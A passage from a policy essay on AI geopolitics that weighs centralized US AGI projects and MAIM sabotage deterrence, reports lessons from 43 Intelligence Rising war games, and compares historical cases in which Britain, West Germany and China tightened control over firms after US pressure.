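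Beijing might also respond to a takeover by racing to AGI, which would matter most if no race had begun. In 2025, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum did not think the United States and China were in such a race yet, although the American government had put "Winning the Race" in the title of its AI plan. Rendall and colleagues point out that at most one side can win, and it might not be the United States.

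### What central control could add

The argument on the other side begins with security. In the chapter *IV. The Project*, Aschenbrenner (2024), a former OpenAI researcher, argues that startups cannot keep out Chinese spies, so their work effectively goes to Beijing. He also argues that decisions about superintelligence need a proper chain of command and should not be left to a company's chief executive. He predicts that the American government will be running some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. In his scenario, the leading labs merge more or less voluntarily, Congress spends trillions of dollars on chips and power, and a group of democracies joins the project.

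Both are reasons for a government to want control, but they affect deterrence only indirectly. Better vetting and guarded networks would make theft and sabotage by insiders harder, but they wouldn't stop a missile. They also might not keep intruders out, at least at first. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) warns that a national project built from existing supply chains could have Chinese components hidden inside its data centers, and that moving production home would take years.

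Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a research note whose authors describe it as rough, works through the trade-offs in more detail. One project would have fewer security systems that could fail and more government help in protecting them. It would also be a more attractive target, so attacks might be more serious and come earlier, before the defenses were ready. A project much bigger than all the private ones combined would also have more buildings and staff to protect.

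The effect on racing is just as uncertain. Pooling the West's chips might speed up American work and lengthen its lead, which would give Washington more time to slow down at a dangerous moment. That benefit shrinks if bureaucracy and lost competition slow the project, and disappears if China responds by merging its own labs. China might also try to hold the project back, for instance by blockading Taiwan, which makes most of the advanced chips. Forethought's low-confidence best guess is that centralizing would do more harm than good, mainly because one project would concentrate so much power that a small group might seize control of the country. It also expects centralizing to intensify the race with China, and thinks regulation could remove much of the harmful competition between private labs.

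A rival that wants a halt might still prefer to deal with a single project. If there are several private labs, the host government has to make promises for competing companies, and each has a reason to carry on if it suspects that the others will. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) takes no position on whether to centralize, but its design shows how such a promise could work. The project would set one list of danger thresholds for all of its research. Private labs have trouble keeping to their own thresholds, and Anthropic's policy allowed it to relax its safeguards if a less careful developer was overtaking it.

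Under this design, the president could order an immediate halt to training. One reason given for this power is the possibility of a diplomatic crisis with a frightened rival. The data centers would have no outside connection, so the order would go through a designated person at the site. A technician could also stop a training run, but only briefly without approval from above. Restarting might require more than a simple majority vote of a civilian board of technical experts. If the project stopped because of a catastrophic risk, the United States would tell China, ideally with evidence of the capability that caused the alarm, and open treaty talks.

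The design also includes a separate office to track Chinese progress, because the people building AGI would have a motive to exaggerate it. Hastings-Woodhouse writes that several Manhattan Project scientists came to believe they had taken too many risks because of wrong estimates of German and Soviet progress. The same office would also prepare for threats by nuclear-armed states to attack the project.

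A president with the power to halt may still not want to use it. Forethought argues that if a government justifies a takeover as the way to beat China, stopping at the crucial moment becomes politically harder, even with a longer lead. Rivals would also need to verify any promised pause, and they could not tell whether work had really stopped at a secure site with no outside connection. Hastings-Woodhouse would have a national laboratory develop ways to verify an agreement, and would keep that team outside the secret core so that it could work with other countries. The precedent is a 1988 experiment in which the United States and the Soviet Union jointly tested methods for measuring nuclear explosions while still competing in weapons. That precedent is encouraging, but a nuclear explosion shakes the ground, while inspectors in a data center would find no physical trace to distinguish a forbidden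 computation from a permitted one.

So central control probably makes a halt easier for a government to order but also makes the government less likely to want one, and its effect on rivals depends heavily on how the government explains the project and whom it lets in. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* proposes a version meant to be less threatening. It argues that if the first AGI project might become something like a world government, it would be better for a coalition of democracies to run it under a temporary arrangement. Countries outside the coalition would get major benefits and credible assurances about their sovereignty. On paper, this directly addresses the fear of domination, but it is much harder to see why Beijing would believe the assurances once the coalition had superintelligence.

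### What a rival can see, and why doubt can lead to attack

A project, whether private or public, can deter or reassure others only if they can tell roughly what it is doing. Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers that MAIM does not meet this requirement, for four connected reasons.

The most basic problem, which DeepSeek's R1 exposed, is that governments count chips and data centers, while progress may depend as much on new algorithms, new model designs and ways of learning more from less data. The same argument applies to the other kinds of evidence in the table.

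| Evidence | What a rival can infer | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Data centers and chip purchases | Roughly how much computing a country could devote to AI | What the machines are running, and how much better algorithms have stretched them |
| Researchers' jobs, travel and publications | Which problems a lab thinks are important | Whether the work has succeeded |
| Released models | The least that the lab can do | What it has kept back |
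| Intercepted messages and stolen files | Plans, results and timing | Whether the material is complete, or planted |

The number of labs to watch makes this worse, and so does speed, since a lab might go from an ordinary project to a decisive one before foreign analysts agreed on what they were seeing. Arnold thinks Beijing has the easier job because American labs have been careless about security, while Chinese companies work inside a state that watches people closely and can require firms to help it. But Chinese companies often publish their models for anyone to download, so foreigners can learn a good deal about them.

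The fourth difficulty is that spying on a lab can itself provoke the host government. A spy who learns how far a lab has got may also steal its methods, and the government cannot tell which was the aim, so it has good reason to block both. It also has a reason to spread false information that makes its labs look slower than they are, because a rival that feels safe will not attack. But if the rival sees through the deception, it will distrust honest reassurances too.

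A government unsure of a rival's progress can wait for better information or attack now, and Arnold worries that it will attack. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a government puts the chance that a rival is close to a breakthrough at 20%, and would lose 1,000 if the breakthrough came. An attack would certainly prevent the breakthrough, but the government would lose 50 to retaliation, whether or not its suspicion was right. If it waited a month, it would learn the truth and attack only if the suspicion was right, but the rival might achieve the breakthrough within that month.

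If the chance of that is 10%, the expected loss from waiting is 0.2 × (0.1 × 1,000 + 0.9 × 50) = 29, which is less than the 50 lost by attacking. If the chance is 50%, the expected loss from waiting is 0.2 × (0.5 × 1,000 + 0.5 × 50) = 105, so attacking at once is better, even though there is an 80% chance that the target is harmless.

The host government can make waiting the better choice for a potential attacker in two ways. It can open its labs enough to cut the suspicion from 20% to 5%, which would reduce the expected loss from waiting to about 26, even in the fast case. It can also threaten retaliation that would raise the loss from attacking from 50 to 150, compared with an expected loss of 115 from waiting. The threat would only delay an attack on a real project by the month, because the other government would still attack once it found the project. A government that hides a harmless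 project does not deter an attack, and it gives up its best way to reduce the suspicion.

The calculation leaves out the other side's fear, which could make matters worse. Each government may conclude that it should strike first because its rival will attack if the rival thinks a breakthrough is near. Both could then act on weak suspicions.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility and sudden advances raise the odds of war, but they blame the race to superintelligence rather than MAIM. They argue that governments will spy on each other and prepare sabotage whatever anyone proposes, so it is better to have agreed steps, inspections and regular talks. The original paper adds that the threat of sabotage gives a state leverage to demand inspections. It also describes hypothetical AI systems that could examine a rival's code on site and report only whether the project complied.

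This is a fair answer to the objection that MAIM causes the danger, but a weaker one to the objection that MAIM cannot work, because someone still has to recognize the right moment to sabotage a project. The AI inspectors would help a great deal, but as Arnold notes, they did not exist when he wrote, and they may arrive too late.

### The critics of MAIM and the replies

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, compare MAIM with nuclear deterrence and find it weaker on seven counts. A nuclear launch is unmistakable, can be seen in time to respond, and is usually easy to trace. The victim's weapons will probably survive to strike back, and the retaliation will almost certainly do terrible damage. The weapons do not launch themselves, and everyone understands all of this. AI development has no equivalent of a launch. It advances in small steps, none of which seems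 worth a war. Sabotage may be hard to trace, and it may fail because a determined state can rebuild a data center or move the training elsewhere.

They also doubt that superintelligence would let one country dominate the others. When they wrote, they put China about six months behind the United States, and China could steal models to keep up. Nuclear states could also harden their arsenals against an AI-assisted first strike.

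Hendrycks and Khoja reply that much of the nuclear comparison is misplaced. MAIM does not rely on retaliation, so questions about surviving a first strike are irrelevant. Nor does it require identifying the saboteur, because an AI project that expects sabotage has a reason to hold back whoever carries it out. They also argue that recursive AI self-improvement could turn one country's lead of a few months into an overwhelming one.

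The reply on attribution is right about denial but hard to reconcile with the rest of MAIM, in which each step of the escalation ladder is also supposed to be a warning. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend covert sabotage partly because training runs are unpredictable enough to hide it among ordinary faults. But a host government that blames ordinary faults will buy better hardware and has no reason to regulate anyone. It is difficult to see how the milder forms of sabotage could both stay secret and send a signal.

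Wildeford and Delaney's more serious objection is that rivals might not dare to sabotage a lab, because its host government can deter them. In 2018 the first Trump administration's nuclear policy left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might then prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war. Wildeford and Delaney describe an alternative in which Washington promises massive retaliation for any sabotage, fortifies its labs, and keeps rivals confused about their progress. They call this strategy risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without clear red lines. The strategy combines two of the reactions open to a host government, defending the lab and concealing it.

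Hendrycks and Khoja come close to supplying evidence for this objection. They argue that deterrence can work without precise red lines, citing American generals' warnings of a nuclear response to attacks on critical infrastructure and the fact that nobody has brought down the American power grid with a cyberattack. If a vague nuclear threat protects the grid, a similar threat could protect an AI lab from sabotage. But a government that expects to lose everything to a superintelligent opponent may take risks to sabotage a lab that it would never take to cause a blackout.

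They argue more convincingly that red lines can be useful even when imprecise. Courts apply words like "reasonable" every day, and states can clarify a vague warning through talks. The line they propose, the start of an intelligence recursion, is fairly specific.

David Abecassis, another critic, doubts that even this line would help. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, he objects that a recursion might last only days or weeks, so a rival would notice it too late. They answer that most projections give months or years, and that inspections could support an earlier line if the recursion proved too close to superintelligence. But the earlier the line, the more it resembles labs' everyday work, such as using AI to write code for the next model. More projects will cross it, and a rival will have to decide which of them to punish.

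Abecassis also questions whether sabotage would hurt a determined state enough to deter it. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND make a similar point in a passage that Hendrycks and Khoja quote. They argue that a state loses its program whether it halts the work itself or a rival sabotages it, so it might as well keep going.

This argument is strong against broad demands but much weaker against narrow ones. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a country's ordinary AI industry is worth 80 to its government and that a successful recursion would add 60. If the government defies the threat, sabotage has a 50% chance of destroying both, so defiance has an expected value of 0.5 × 140 = 70. If the rival demands an end to all frontier work, obeying leaves the government with nothing, so it defies, as the RAND paper predicts. If the rival demands only that the labs keep humans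 in charge of AI research, obeying preserves the 80, so the government does better to comply. The government could also write this narrower demand into a regulation.

Hendrycks and Khoja instead argue that a state that races regardless must spend heavily on protection, which leaves less for research, and that threats aimed at the riskiest methods may push it toward safer ones. Its refusal to negotiate would also reveal its purpose to everyone else. These points may be true, but they weaken the claim from preventing the project to slowing it and revealing its purpose. They add that in practice no state would accept these consequences, which is the point their critics dispute.

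The RAND paper also calls the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive", and warns that poor intelligence could lead to premature attacks. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the bid for total power is the coercive act, and that sabotage is self-defense. They concede that most people do not yet see it this way, but expect opinion to shift as officials grasp the stakes. Wildeford and Delaney stress that the shift would have to be large, because governments now treat training a model as normal business and bombing a data center as an outrage. Until opinion shifts, a host government whose lab was attacked could expect much sympathy at home and abroad, and would find retaliating easier than regulating the lab.

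### Forty-three games of Intelligence Rising

All of these arguments rest on guesses about what leaders would do. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) offers a different kind of evidence, from 43 games of a role-playing exercise called Intelligence Rising, with almost 200 hours of play between September 2020 and July 2024.

Players form four teams. Two represent the American and Chinese governments, and two represent technology companies such as Microsoft and Tencent. Each turn covers about two years. In a turn, a team chooses up to two policy actions and where to direct its research effort, and it can keep either choice secret. Teams commit to their choices before seeing what the others have done, and a facilitator then decides what happens, often using dice. The game builds toward AI powerful enough to transform society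 as deeply as farming or the steam engine did.

Most games had 8 to 12 players, but five sessions at conferences of the effective altruism movement, which takes AI risk very seriously, had 20 to 60. The other groups came from think tanks, universities, training courses, AI companies and insurers. At least 39 games included someone working in or training for AI development or governance. The players were mostly young, well educated and from Europe or North America.

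The paper reports that governments raced each other directly in "a large minority" of games, and that this often required nationalization, a term it uses to include some partnerships between state and company. In most games, governments competed indirectly by funding companies, buying from them or forming partnerships with them. The paper gives no exact count of nationalizations.

The Chinese government and its company often behaved as one team from the start, sometimes sitting at the same table without being told to, and full nationalization usually came late in the game. The American government had to bargain with its companies, offering friendly regulation or resources in return for cooperation. When it did move toward control, the result was usually a partnership in which the state provided military protection but the company still decided whether to deploy the final system. This is awkward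 for a foreign rival, because the project has military protection and the government the rival can threaten does not control deployment.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues judge that nationalization, especially with an international agreement, solved the coordination problem better than anything else the players tried. This fits the argument that one party can promise a halt more easily than several can. But players reached agreements to slow down or develop the technology jointly in only a few games, and defections were common. When the facilitator privately asked each party whether it was keeping its word, usually at least one was not.

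Secrecy was much more common than agreement, though the paper doesn't count secret projects either. In most games, teams behaved well in public but secretly broke their commitments. American companies acted without their government's knowledge far more often than Chinese ones did. Hidden research seldom stayed safe, because theft of models or methods was among the most frequent events in the series. A team that had concealed its work for several turns could find near the end that a rival had stolen it. In the worked example earlier, concealment lowered the risk of detection in exchange for a fixed loss. In the games, it also started a hacking contest, which the team that had invested more in cyberattack tended to win.

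In quite a few games, the side that was behind then attacked to stop the leader from finishing, typically after learning through espionage or published research that the leader was close. Some attacks were digital and some military, and in a few games the players used nuclear weapons. In about a third of the more recent games, China moved against Taiwan, mainly because of its chip factories. The facilitators noticed that an open build-up of military forces could be less destabilizing than a build-up of cyber power, perhaps because teams could build cyber power in private. They came away more worried about war over AI and more convinced that rivals need a guarantee that they will keep their independence whoever wins.

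No team delayed deploying its final system because of an immediate safety concern, although the facilitators offered that choice in almost every game. Some teams did stop development earlier, and those games often avoided disaster. This suggests that a rival should press the host government early, before the lab has a finished system.

The games have serious weaknesses as evidence about real governments, including on nationalization. The facilitators made it harder for the American team to take over a company than for the Chinese team, by adding tests that represented opposition in Congress or a lawsuit. This is part of the reason takeovers were rarer on the American side. The games' design also helps explain the finding that governments reacted slowly. The designers intended companies to outpace governments that did not plan, and a team limited to two policy actions every two years cannot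 respond in a week.

The evidence is also limited. Three people designed the game, ran it and wrote up the lessons. They filled in reports for only 17 of the 43 games and relied on memory and discussion for much of the rest. Players from Europe and America had to imagine how Chinese leaders think, and the facilitators saw that even Americans struggled to switch between playing a Democratic and a Republican president.

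Other limits would remain even in a better-run exercise. Players don't risk losing a city or an election. If they think the game is about to end, they have little reason to keep a promise, whereas real governments have to live with each other afterward. Two or three players who agree on a move can also make it at once, without having to persuade a finance ministry that fears sanctions or a general who doubts the intelligence. The games can reveal a sequence of events that planners had overlooked, such as a partnership that leaves the company in charge of deployment, but they can't show how likely it is. Labs were nationalized in a large minority of games, but that share is not an estimate of the chance that Washington or Beijing will nationalize one.

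## Governments that tightened control over private firms after foreign pressure

Real governments have faced the same choice as the players of Intelligence Rising. The United States pressed Britain in the 1860s, West Germany in the 1980s and China from the 1990s over what companies in those countries were selling abroad. Each government at first denied the charge, doubted the evidence or said it lacked the legal power to act, but later tightened its control.

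### Britain and the Confederate warships

When the American Civil War began in 1861, Britain declared itself neutral. The Confederacy had almost no navy, so it sent an agent, James Bulloch, to order ships from private yards in Liverpool. The Foreign Enlistment Act of 1819 made it an offense to equip or arm a warship in Britain for either side. Bulloch took legal advice and planned to avoid the law by having his ships leave port unarmed, under a false identity, and take on their guns elsewhere.

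Charles Francis Adams, the American minister in London, complained about the first ship on February 18, 1862. Customs officers in Liverpool believed the builder's story that it was meant for Italy, and it sailed in March. On June 23 he complained about a second ship, then known only as yard number 290. *'Due Diligence' and the British Government's Response to Confederate Ship Procurement* (Fanthorpe, 2025) follows that complaint through the British offices almost day by day. On June 30 the government's lawyers advised that the ship was probably illegal if the American account was accurate, and that local customs officers should investigate, but the officers did not. On July 11 the customs department's solicitor dismissed the American evidence as mostly hearsay. Better affidavits arrived on July 23 but stayed for five days with a law officer who had become mentally ill. On July 29 his colleagues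 advised detaining the ship, but it left Liverpool that day, supposedly for a sea trial. The order to hold it reached the port two days later.

Someone had also warned Bulloch. The ship took on its guns near the Azores and became the Alabama. The Alabama and the other British-built cruisers burned or captured more than 150 American merchant ships, and many American owners re-registered their vessels as British.

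When the Americans protested, Lord Russell, the foreign secretary, replied that the law required proof before a seizure and that his government had neglected no legal duty. He considered a stronger law, and the government's lawyers approved, but he dropped the idea in February 1863 because the cabinet saw no way to improve the existing law.

In *The Laird Rams*, the historian E. D. Adams (1925) credits the change that followed to an unstated American threat. On March 2, 1863, Congress passed a bill that let the president license privateers, private ships authorized to attack an enemy's ships. Because the Confederacy had hardly any merchant ships to attack, Lord Lyons, the British minister in Washington, feared that the privateers would interfere with British trade, and he hinted that this would mean war. Secretary of State William Seward told him that only good news from England could avert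 the measure. In April, Britain seized the Alexandra, another ship under construction for the Confederates, and Seward set the plan aside.

British commercial interests were also shifting. In June a group of Liverpool shipowners asked for a stricter law. They reasoned that in a future war Britain's enemies could build raiders in neutral ports and use them to attack British trade.

A jury rejected the government's case over the Alexandra within minutes. By then the Laird yard, which had built the Alabama, was finishing two armored ships with underwater rams, designed to break the Union's blockade of Southern ports. Bulloch, the Confederate agent, had sold them on paper to a French firm, supposedly for Egypt. Russell, the British foreign secretary, asked his diplomats and learned that the story was false, but his lawyers still saw no evidence that would stand up in court. On September 3, 1863,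 he ordered officials to stop the ships anyway. Two days later the American minister, who had not heard of the order, warned him that letting the rams escape would mean war.

Customs officers seized the rams in October, but the government bought the ships rather than face a trial it could easily lose. According to English (2016), a naval history also called *The Laird Rams*, the nominal French owners accepted £195,000 on May 20, 1864, and Laird was to receive another £25,000 for finishing the work. The purchase also spared the shipyard a loss and prevented France from getting the ships. The Royal Navy commissioned them in 1865 as the Scorpion and the Wivern.

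Britain's takeover of the rams was an early case of a state acquiring a private asset to end a foreign dispute. It satisfied the US government, which feared the Confederate navy much more than the British one. The rams were still as dangerous, but Britain was not going to use them against the Union blockade.

Historians disagree about whether British policy changed in 1863. Fanthorpe argues that ministers took the complaints seriously from the first ship onward but failed because the government was slow and clumsy. E. D. Adams dates a new policy to that spring. Both accounts undermine the popular version, in which the "this is war" note forced Russell to detain the ships, because the order to detain them came before the note. But a wish to enforce the law doesn't explain why a minister would detain two ships against his lawyers' advice. Lyons had written in April that Britain should stop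 the ships without letting Americans think that their threats had worked. A government that follows such advice will leave a record that understates the effect of foreign pressure.

The conduct continued for a time. In November 1863 Confederate agents acquired a former Royal Navy ship at the government's dockyard in Sheerness, where some of the staff helped prepare it for sea. Another cruiser, the Shenandoah, secretly took on recruits in Melbourne in 1865.

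Parliament did not change the law until 1870, five years after the American Civil War ended. According to *The Foreign Enlistment Act, International Law, and British Politics, 1819–2014* (Arielli, Frei and Van Hulle, 2015), a commission of lawyers recommended reform in 1867, but nothing happened until France and Prussia went to war on July 19, 1870. The new act received royal assent three weeks later. Robert Collier, the attorney general who defended it, had written the legal opinion that the Americans submitted against the *Alabama* in 1862. He told Parliament that the aim was to enforce neutrality at home, not to satisfy foreign powers.

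The Foreign Enlistment Act 1870 closed the gaps that Bulloch had used. It banned building a ship, not just arming one, if the builder had reasonable cause to believe that a country at war with a friendly state would use it. If such a country had ordered or paid for a ship and then used it in its navy, the builder had to prove that he had not known how it would be used. A minister could detain a ship on reasonable suspicion, and the owner could recover his losses if a court found the suspicion baseless. Arielli et al. report that officials detained more ships in the wars that followed, up to the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05, and that none of these cases went to court. Shipbuilders complained that they were losing orders to countries without these restrictions, such as Germany.

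### The Geneva award

In the Treaty of Washington, signed on May 8, 1871, Britain and the United States sent the dispute over the cruisers to five arbitrators. The treaty required neutral governments to use "due diligence" to stop warships for either side from being fitted out in their ports or leaving them. Law360 Canada's *Modern international arbitration* points out that Britain effectively conceded liability when it agreed to apply this rule to past events. The United States chose Charles Francis Adams, who had sent the complaints, as its arbitrator. Italy, Switzerland and Brazil supplied the neutral majority.

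In *The Geneva Award in the "Alabama" Claims*, dated September 14, 1872, the tribunal ordered Britain to pay $15.5 million in gold (about £3.2 million), some fourteen times what the government had spent on the rams. All five arbitrators held Britain at fault over the Alabama, though the British one gave his own reasons. The tribunal found that Britain had ignored repeated warnings while the ship was being built and had issued its orders too late to be carried out.

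Two parts of the reasoning apply well beyond ships. The tribunal held that a government must take care "in exact proportion to the risks" that its failure would create for others. It also held that Britain was responsible for the limits of the 1819 act, on which it had based much of its defense, and could not use weak laws as an excuse.

The tribunal still held Britain responsible only where it was at fault, so it judged each ship separately. The arbitrators unanimously cleared Britain over the Georgia, which had also escaped, because the Foreign Office had passed on the American complaint within half an hour, although a follow-up letter to Guernsey went to the Isle of Man by mistake. They also found no fault in the Shenandoah's departure from London, but held Britain responsible, by three votes to two, for what the ship did after Melbourne. They refused to award the cost of hunting the cruisers,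 and they rejected the American claims for indirect damages, according to the Library of Congress' *The Alabama Arbitration Geneva 1872* (2023).

Under the Geneva standard, a government that had never passed a law on frontier AI labs would have little defense. The standard requires care in proportion to the risk, so it would become stricter as models became more dangerous. If a lab's mistake could kill millions of people, the government would have to take nearly every available precaution. Fault-based and strict responsibility would then differ only for accidents that no government could have prevented.

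But this precedent is rare. Opinio Juris' *The Alabama Claims Commission* (2006) quotes the British judge Lord Bingham, who called it one of very few occasions when the world's leading nation let a body that could outvote it decide such an important issue. Britain agreed to this six years after the war, when the ships could do no more harm and only money was at stake.

### West Germany and the plant at Rabta

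In the 1980s a West German company, Imhausen-Chemie, helped Libya build a factory at Rabta, south of Tripoli, that could make mustard gas and nerve gas. Libya said the factory would produce medicines. Firms from about a dozen countries took part, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Libya Chemical Facilities*, but Imhausen had the central role. The plans came from Salzgitter, which the West German state owned.

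The United States began to press West Germany about Libya's chemical weapons in March 1984. On May 18, 1988, it gave the West German foreign ministry a note that named the firm Imhausen. That November, the American secretary of state and the director of the CIA briefed Chancellor Helmut Kohl and Foreign Minister Hans-Dietrich Genscher in person. These dates come from the West German government's report to its parliament, which US Senator Jesse Helms summarized in the Senate in *Warnings of West German Involvement in Libya's Poison Gas Complex* (1989). According to Helms, Genscher reportedly did not learn of the May note until January 1989.

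Helms counted 24 reports by West German intelligence on Libyan chemical weapons, starting in April 1980, and concluded that officials knew their superiors did not want to hear about the subject. The count makes the government look better informed than it was, because many of the reports concerned other suspected sites and Rabta does not appear until June 1987. According to *Chemical Weapons Proliferation* (Zanders and Remacle, 1991), the intelligence service had also believed for more than five years that German firms had equipped a poison gas plant at Abu Kammash. It withdrew that judgment on October 13, 1988. The mistake gave the government some reason to doubt the next accusation, especially one from an ally that had bombed Tripoli two years earlier. But that same day, the service also reported that German firms were extensively involved at Rabta.

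American officials lost patience and went to the press. The story reached the front page of the New York Times on January 1, 1989, a few days before an international conference on chemical weapons opened in Paris. The West German government first replied that its inquiry had so far not proved the charges, as The New York Times (1989) reported on January 4. After several days of irritable denials, it acknowledged "indications" that the Americans were right, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *'Weapons of Ill Repute'*. In February it admitted that it had known since 1980 that Libya was developing a chemical weapons plant.

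The evidence had improved only a little between November and January, and the main change was that voters, allies and the delegates in Paris could now read it. Denial had worked while the accusation stayed in diplomatic notes, but it failed within days once the accusation was public. This roughly matches the prediction in the earlier worked example that a government turns to regulation when it can no longer get away with denial.

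Police arrested the head of the company, Jürgen Hippenstiel-Imhausen, on May 10, 1989. JTA's *Executive Admits He Knew in 1986 Firm Helped Libya with Poison Gas* reports that he pleaded guilty in June 1990 to breaking export law and evading taxes, but maintained that the plant was for medicines. He received five years in prison. By October 1991, when a court sentenced three more Germans, prosecutors had 12 other cases pending, according to the Los Angeles Times' *3 Germans Sentenced in Libya Poison Gas Case*.

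The law took longer. The cabinet made its first proposals in February 1989, but they met opposition in parliament's economics committee, and the final draft was not ready until May 1990. Critics accused the governing Christian Democrats of deliberate delay, and Zanders and Remacle suspect that the affair resurfaced in March 1990 because of renewed American concern. According to Acamedia's summary, the law passed in October 1990 set a prison term of two to 15 years for intentionally helping to produce nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. It covered Germans working abroad, which mattered because much of what Libya needed was expertise.

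Imhausen's part in the trade stopped only after the company had delivered the plant. JTA's *Libya Reported Making Poison Gas at Suspect Chemical Plant in Rabta* cites a West German customs officer who said, while Imhausen's former head was in jail awaiting trial, that Libyan agents were approaching many other German firms for chemicals. Another JTA report describes more than 100 West German technicians working on a Libyan missile project. Investigations during the Gulf War found that German companies had supplied Iraq's chemical weapons program. Most of this happened before the new law could have had any effect, so it shows how widespread the problem was but little about whether the law worked.

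A suspicious fire in March 1990 reportedly put the Rabta plant out of action. Libya's leader, Muammar Gaddafi, accused the United States and West Germany of sabotage. If he was right, the two governments were not relying on export law alone to stop the plant.

### China's missile and nuclear exporters

China's exporters were mostly state-owned, so the Chinese government could hardly claim that it had no authority over them. But when one of them sold Pakistan ring magnets for uranium-enrichment centrifuges in the mid-1990s, Chinese leaders told Washington that they had been unaware of the sale. In May 1996 the Clinton administration decided against sanctions, saying it had no evidence that the Chinese government had deliberately helped Pakistan's weapons program. In return, China promised not to assist nuclear facilities closed to international inspectors, and in 1997 it issued rules on nuclear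 exports.

The dispute over missiles lasted longer. The United States imposed sanctions in 1991 and 1993 over Chinese missile sales to Pakistan, and it later accused Chinese companies of helping Iran as well. China wanted to launch American-made satellites on its own rockets, which required American export licenses that Washington could offer in return for concessions. On November 21, 2000, China promised not to help any country develop missiles that could carry nuclear weapons, meaning those able to carry 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometers (Gordon 2002, *China Issues Missile Export Controls*). This threshold matched the guidelines of the Missile Technology Control Regime, an export-control group that China had not joined. In exchange, the United States waived some sanctions and agreed to resume issuing the satellite licenses, according to The National Interest's *China and Non-Proliferation*.

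The bargain broke down within a year. On September 1, 2001, the United States imposed new sanctions and again blocked satellite exports because a Chinese company had sent missile technology to Pakistan. China published its missile export rules on August 25, 2002, during preparations for an October summit between Presidents Bush and Jiang (Congressional Research Service, 2003). It issued rules on chemical, biological and other military exports later that year.

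In *Reluctant Restraint*, Medeiros argues that American diplomacy played a significant and lasting part in this change, partly by bringing Chinese leaders to recognize the dangers of proliferation. The timing fits his argument, since the rules came after sanctions and just before a summit. But Beijing was changing in other ways at the same time, and in *Putting Reins on the Dragon*, West (2007) found nine possible explanations worth testing for China's export controls. Sanctions and licenses may explain why the rules appeared in August 2002, but they don't necessarily explain why China went on to build a whole system of controls.

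China's enforcement was weaker than its rules. In July 2003 an American official was still singling out two large Chinese arms exporters while urging Beijing to tighten its missile controls. The longest-running case is that of Li Fangwei, a businessman from the port of Dalian better known as Karl Lee. American authorities accuse him of supplying Iran's missile program with metals and other materials through a changing set of front companies. The Treasury sanctioned his main company in 2006, and prosecutors in Manhattan charged him in 2009. In 2014 federal prosecutors brought new charges and the State Department offered up to $5 million for information leading to his arrest, but China did not extradite him.

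Lee was a private trader and apparently of no great value to the Chinese state, so it is hard to argue that Beijing protected him for the sake of its own power. Perhaps local officials had other priorities, or Beijing did not want to be seen obeying an American indictment. His case suggests that a government can tighten control over its big exporters and still leave small dealers able to operate.

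### What moved each government

| | Britain | West Germany | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Mostly hearsay at first, and never enough for a court in the case of the rams | Detailed by late 1988, and largely in the government's own files | American intelligence, which Beijing often disputed |
| Capacity | A weak law and slow offices | Capable offices and loose export controls | Strong control over state companies, but few export rules before the late 1990s |
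| Value of the firm to the state | An important shipyard, but only a few of its orders were at stake | Low for Imhausen, higher for the export industry as a whole | High for the state companies and for ties with Pakistan |
| Time taken | 18 months from the first complaint about a ship to the order stopping the rams, and over eight years to the new law | A year from the note naming Imhausen to the arrest, and over two years to the new law | 21 months from the promise of missile rules to their publication, and 11 years from the first missile sanctions |

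Russell and the Bonn government both acted when inaction began to look more dangerous than action. Russell feared a war at sea and a precedent that Britain's future enemies could use, while Bonn feared public disgrace in front of its allies. Better evidence did not bring faster action. Russell stopped the rams even though his lawyers told him that he had no case, while Bonn did nothing for months despite having a good one.

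The firm's value to the state influenced the terms of the settlement more. West Germany sent Imhausen's managers to prison and paid nobody. Britain bought the rams, so neither the yard nor the nominal owners lost money. With China, the United States lifted sanctions and offered satellite licenses in return for a promise that Chinese companies soon broke. The more a government has to give up, the more likely the pressuring state will need to offer incentives as well as make threats.

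State ownership did not prevent such incidents. Workers at a royal dockyard helped the Confederates, a state-owned German company drew up the plans for Rabta, and Chinese state companies sold the magnets and missile parts. A government that takes over an AI lab may likewise not know what the lab is doing.

These three are also cases where pressure eventually worked. Other governments have kept up denials for years or hidden the program, so nobody can estimate from these three how often a threatened government regulates.

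### How a frontier lab differs

The largest difference between these cases and AI is what the pressuring state asks the host to give up. Britain lost some orders from a rebel government it had never recognized, West Germany lost a little trade with Libya, and China lost sales and some influence in Pakistan and Iran. None of them had to give up a source of its own military power, and Britain added two warships to its fleet. A government that stops a frontier AI lab may be giving up what it expects its future economy and defense to depend on. It will want far more in return than satellite licenses, and it may prefer to threaten retaliation.

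For the same reason, the solution that worked for the rams could make an AI dispute worse. Washington was content for the Royal Navy to have the ships, but Beijing would hardly welcome the American government taking control of a frontier lab.

The balance of power was also different in these earlier cases. West Germany depended on the United States for its defense, and China in 2002 wanted American technology and a successful summit. Britain was the stronger naval power, but privateers could have attacked its huge merchant fleet. The United States and China now have less to offer each other in AI and more reason to suspect that any concession will help a rival.

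Officials could also seize ships and chemical plants. A warship has to leave through a harbor, yet the British still missed the Alabama by two days. An AI model can leave as a copied file, and customs officers have nothing to intercept when research stays inside the lab. The US government's order against Anthropic in June 2026 took effect much faster than Russell's orders did, but it did not restrict the lab's internal research.

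Delay is also more dangerous with AI. Britain paid for the Alabama's damage ten years later, but a government that took 18 months to stop a lab might be too late if AI systems had begun to improve themselves.

The history is a better guide to narrower disputes. If a lab sold hacking tools to a hostile third country, or let its agents break into foreign networks, its government could stop the conduct without giving up the lab, much as Britain stopped the rams and kept the shipyard. The Liverpool shipowners' argument could also apply, since a government might accept a limit on its own labs because it wants the same limit on other countries' labs.

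## Governments that denied involvement or hid programs

West Germany's denials about Rabta lasted only days once newspapers had the story. In 2004 the United States accepted Pakistan's account of a more serious trade, in nuclear weapons technology, even though that account was less plausible than West Germany's.

### Pakistan and the Khan network

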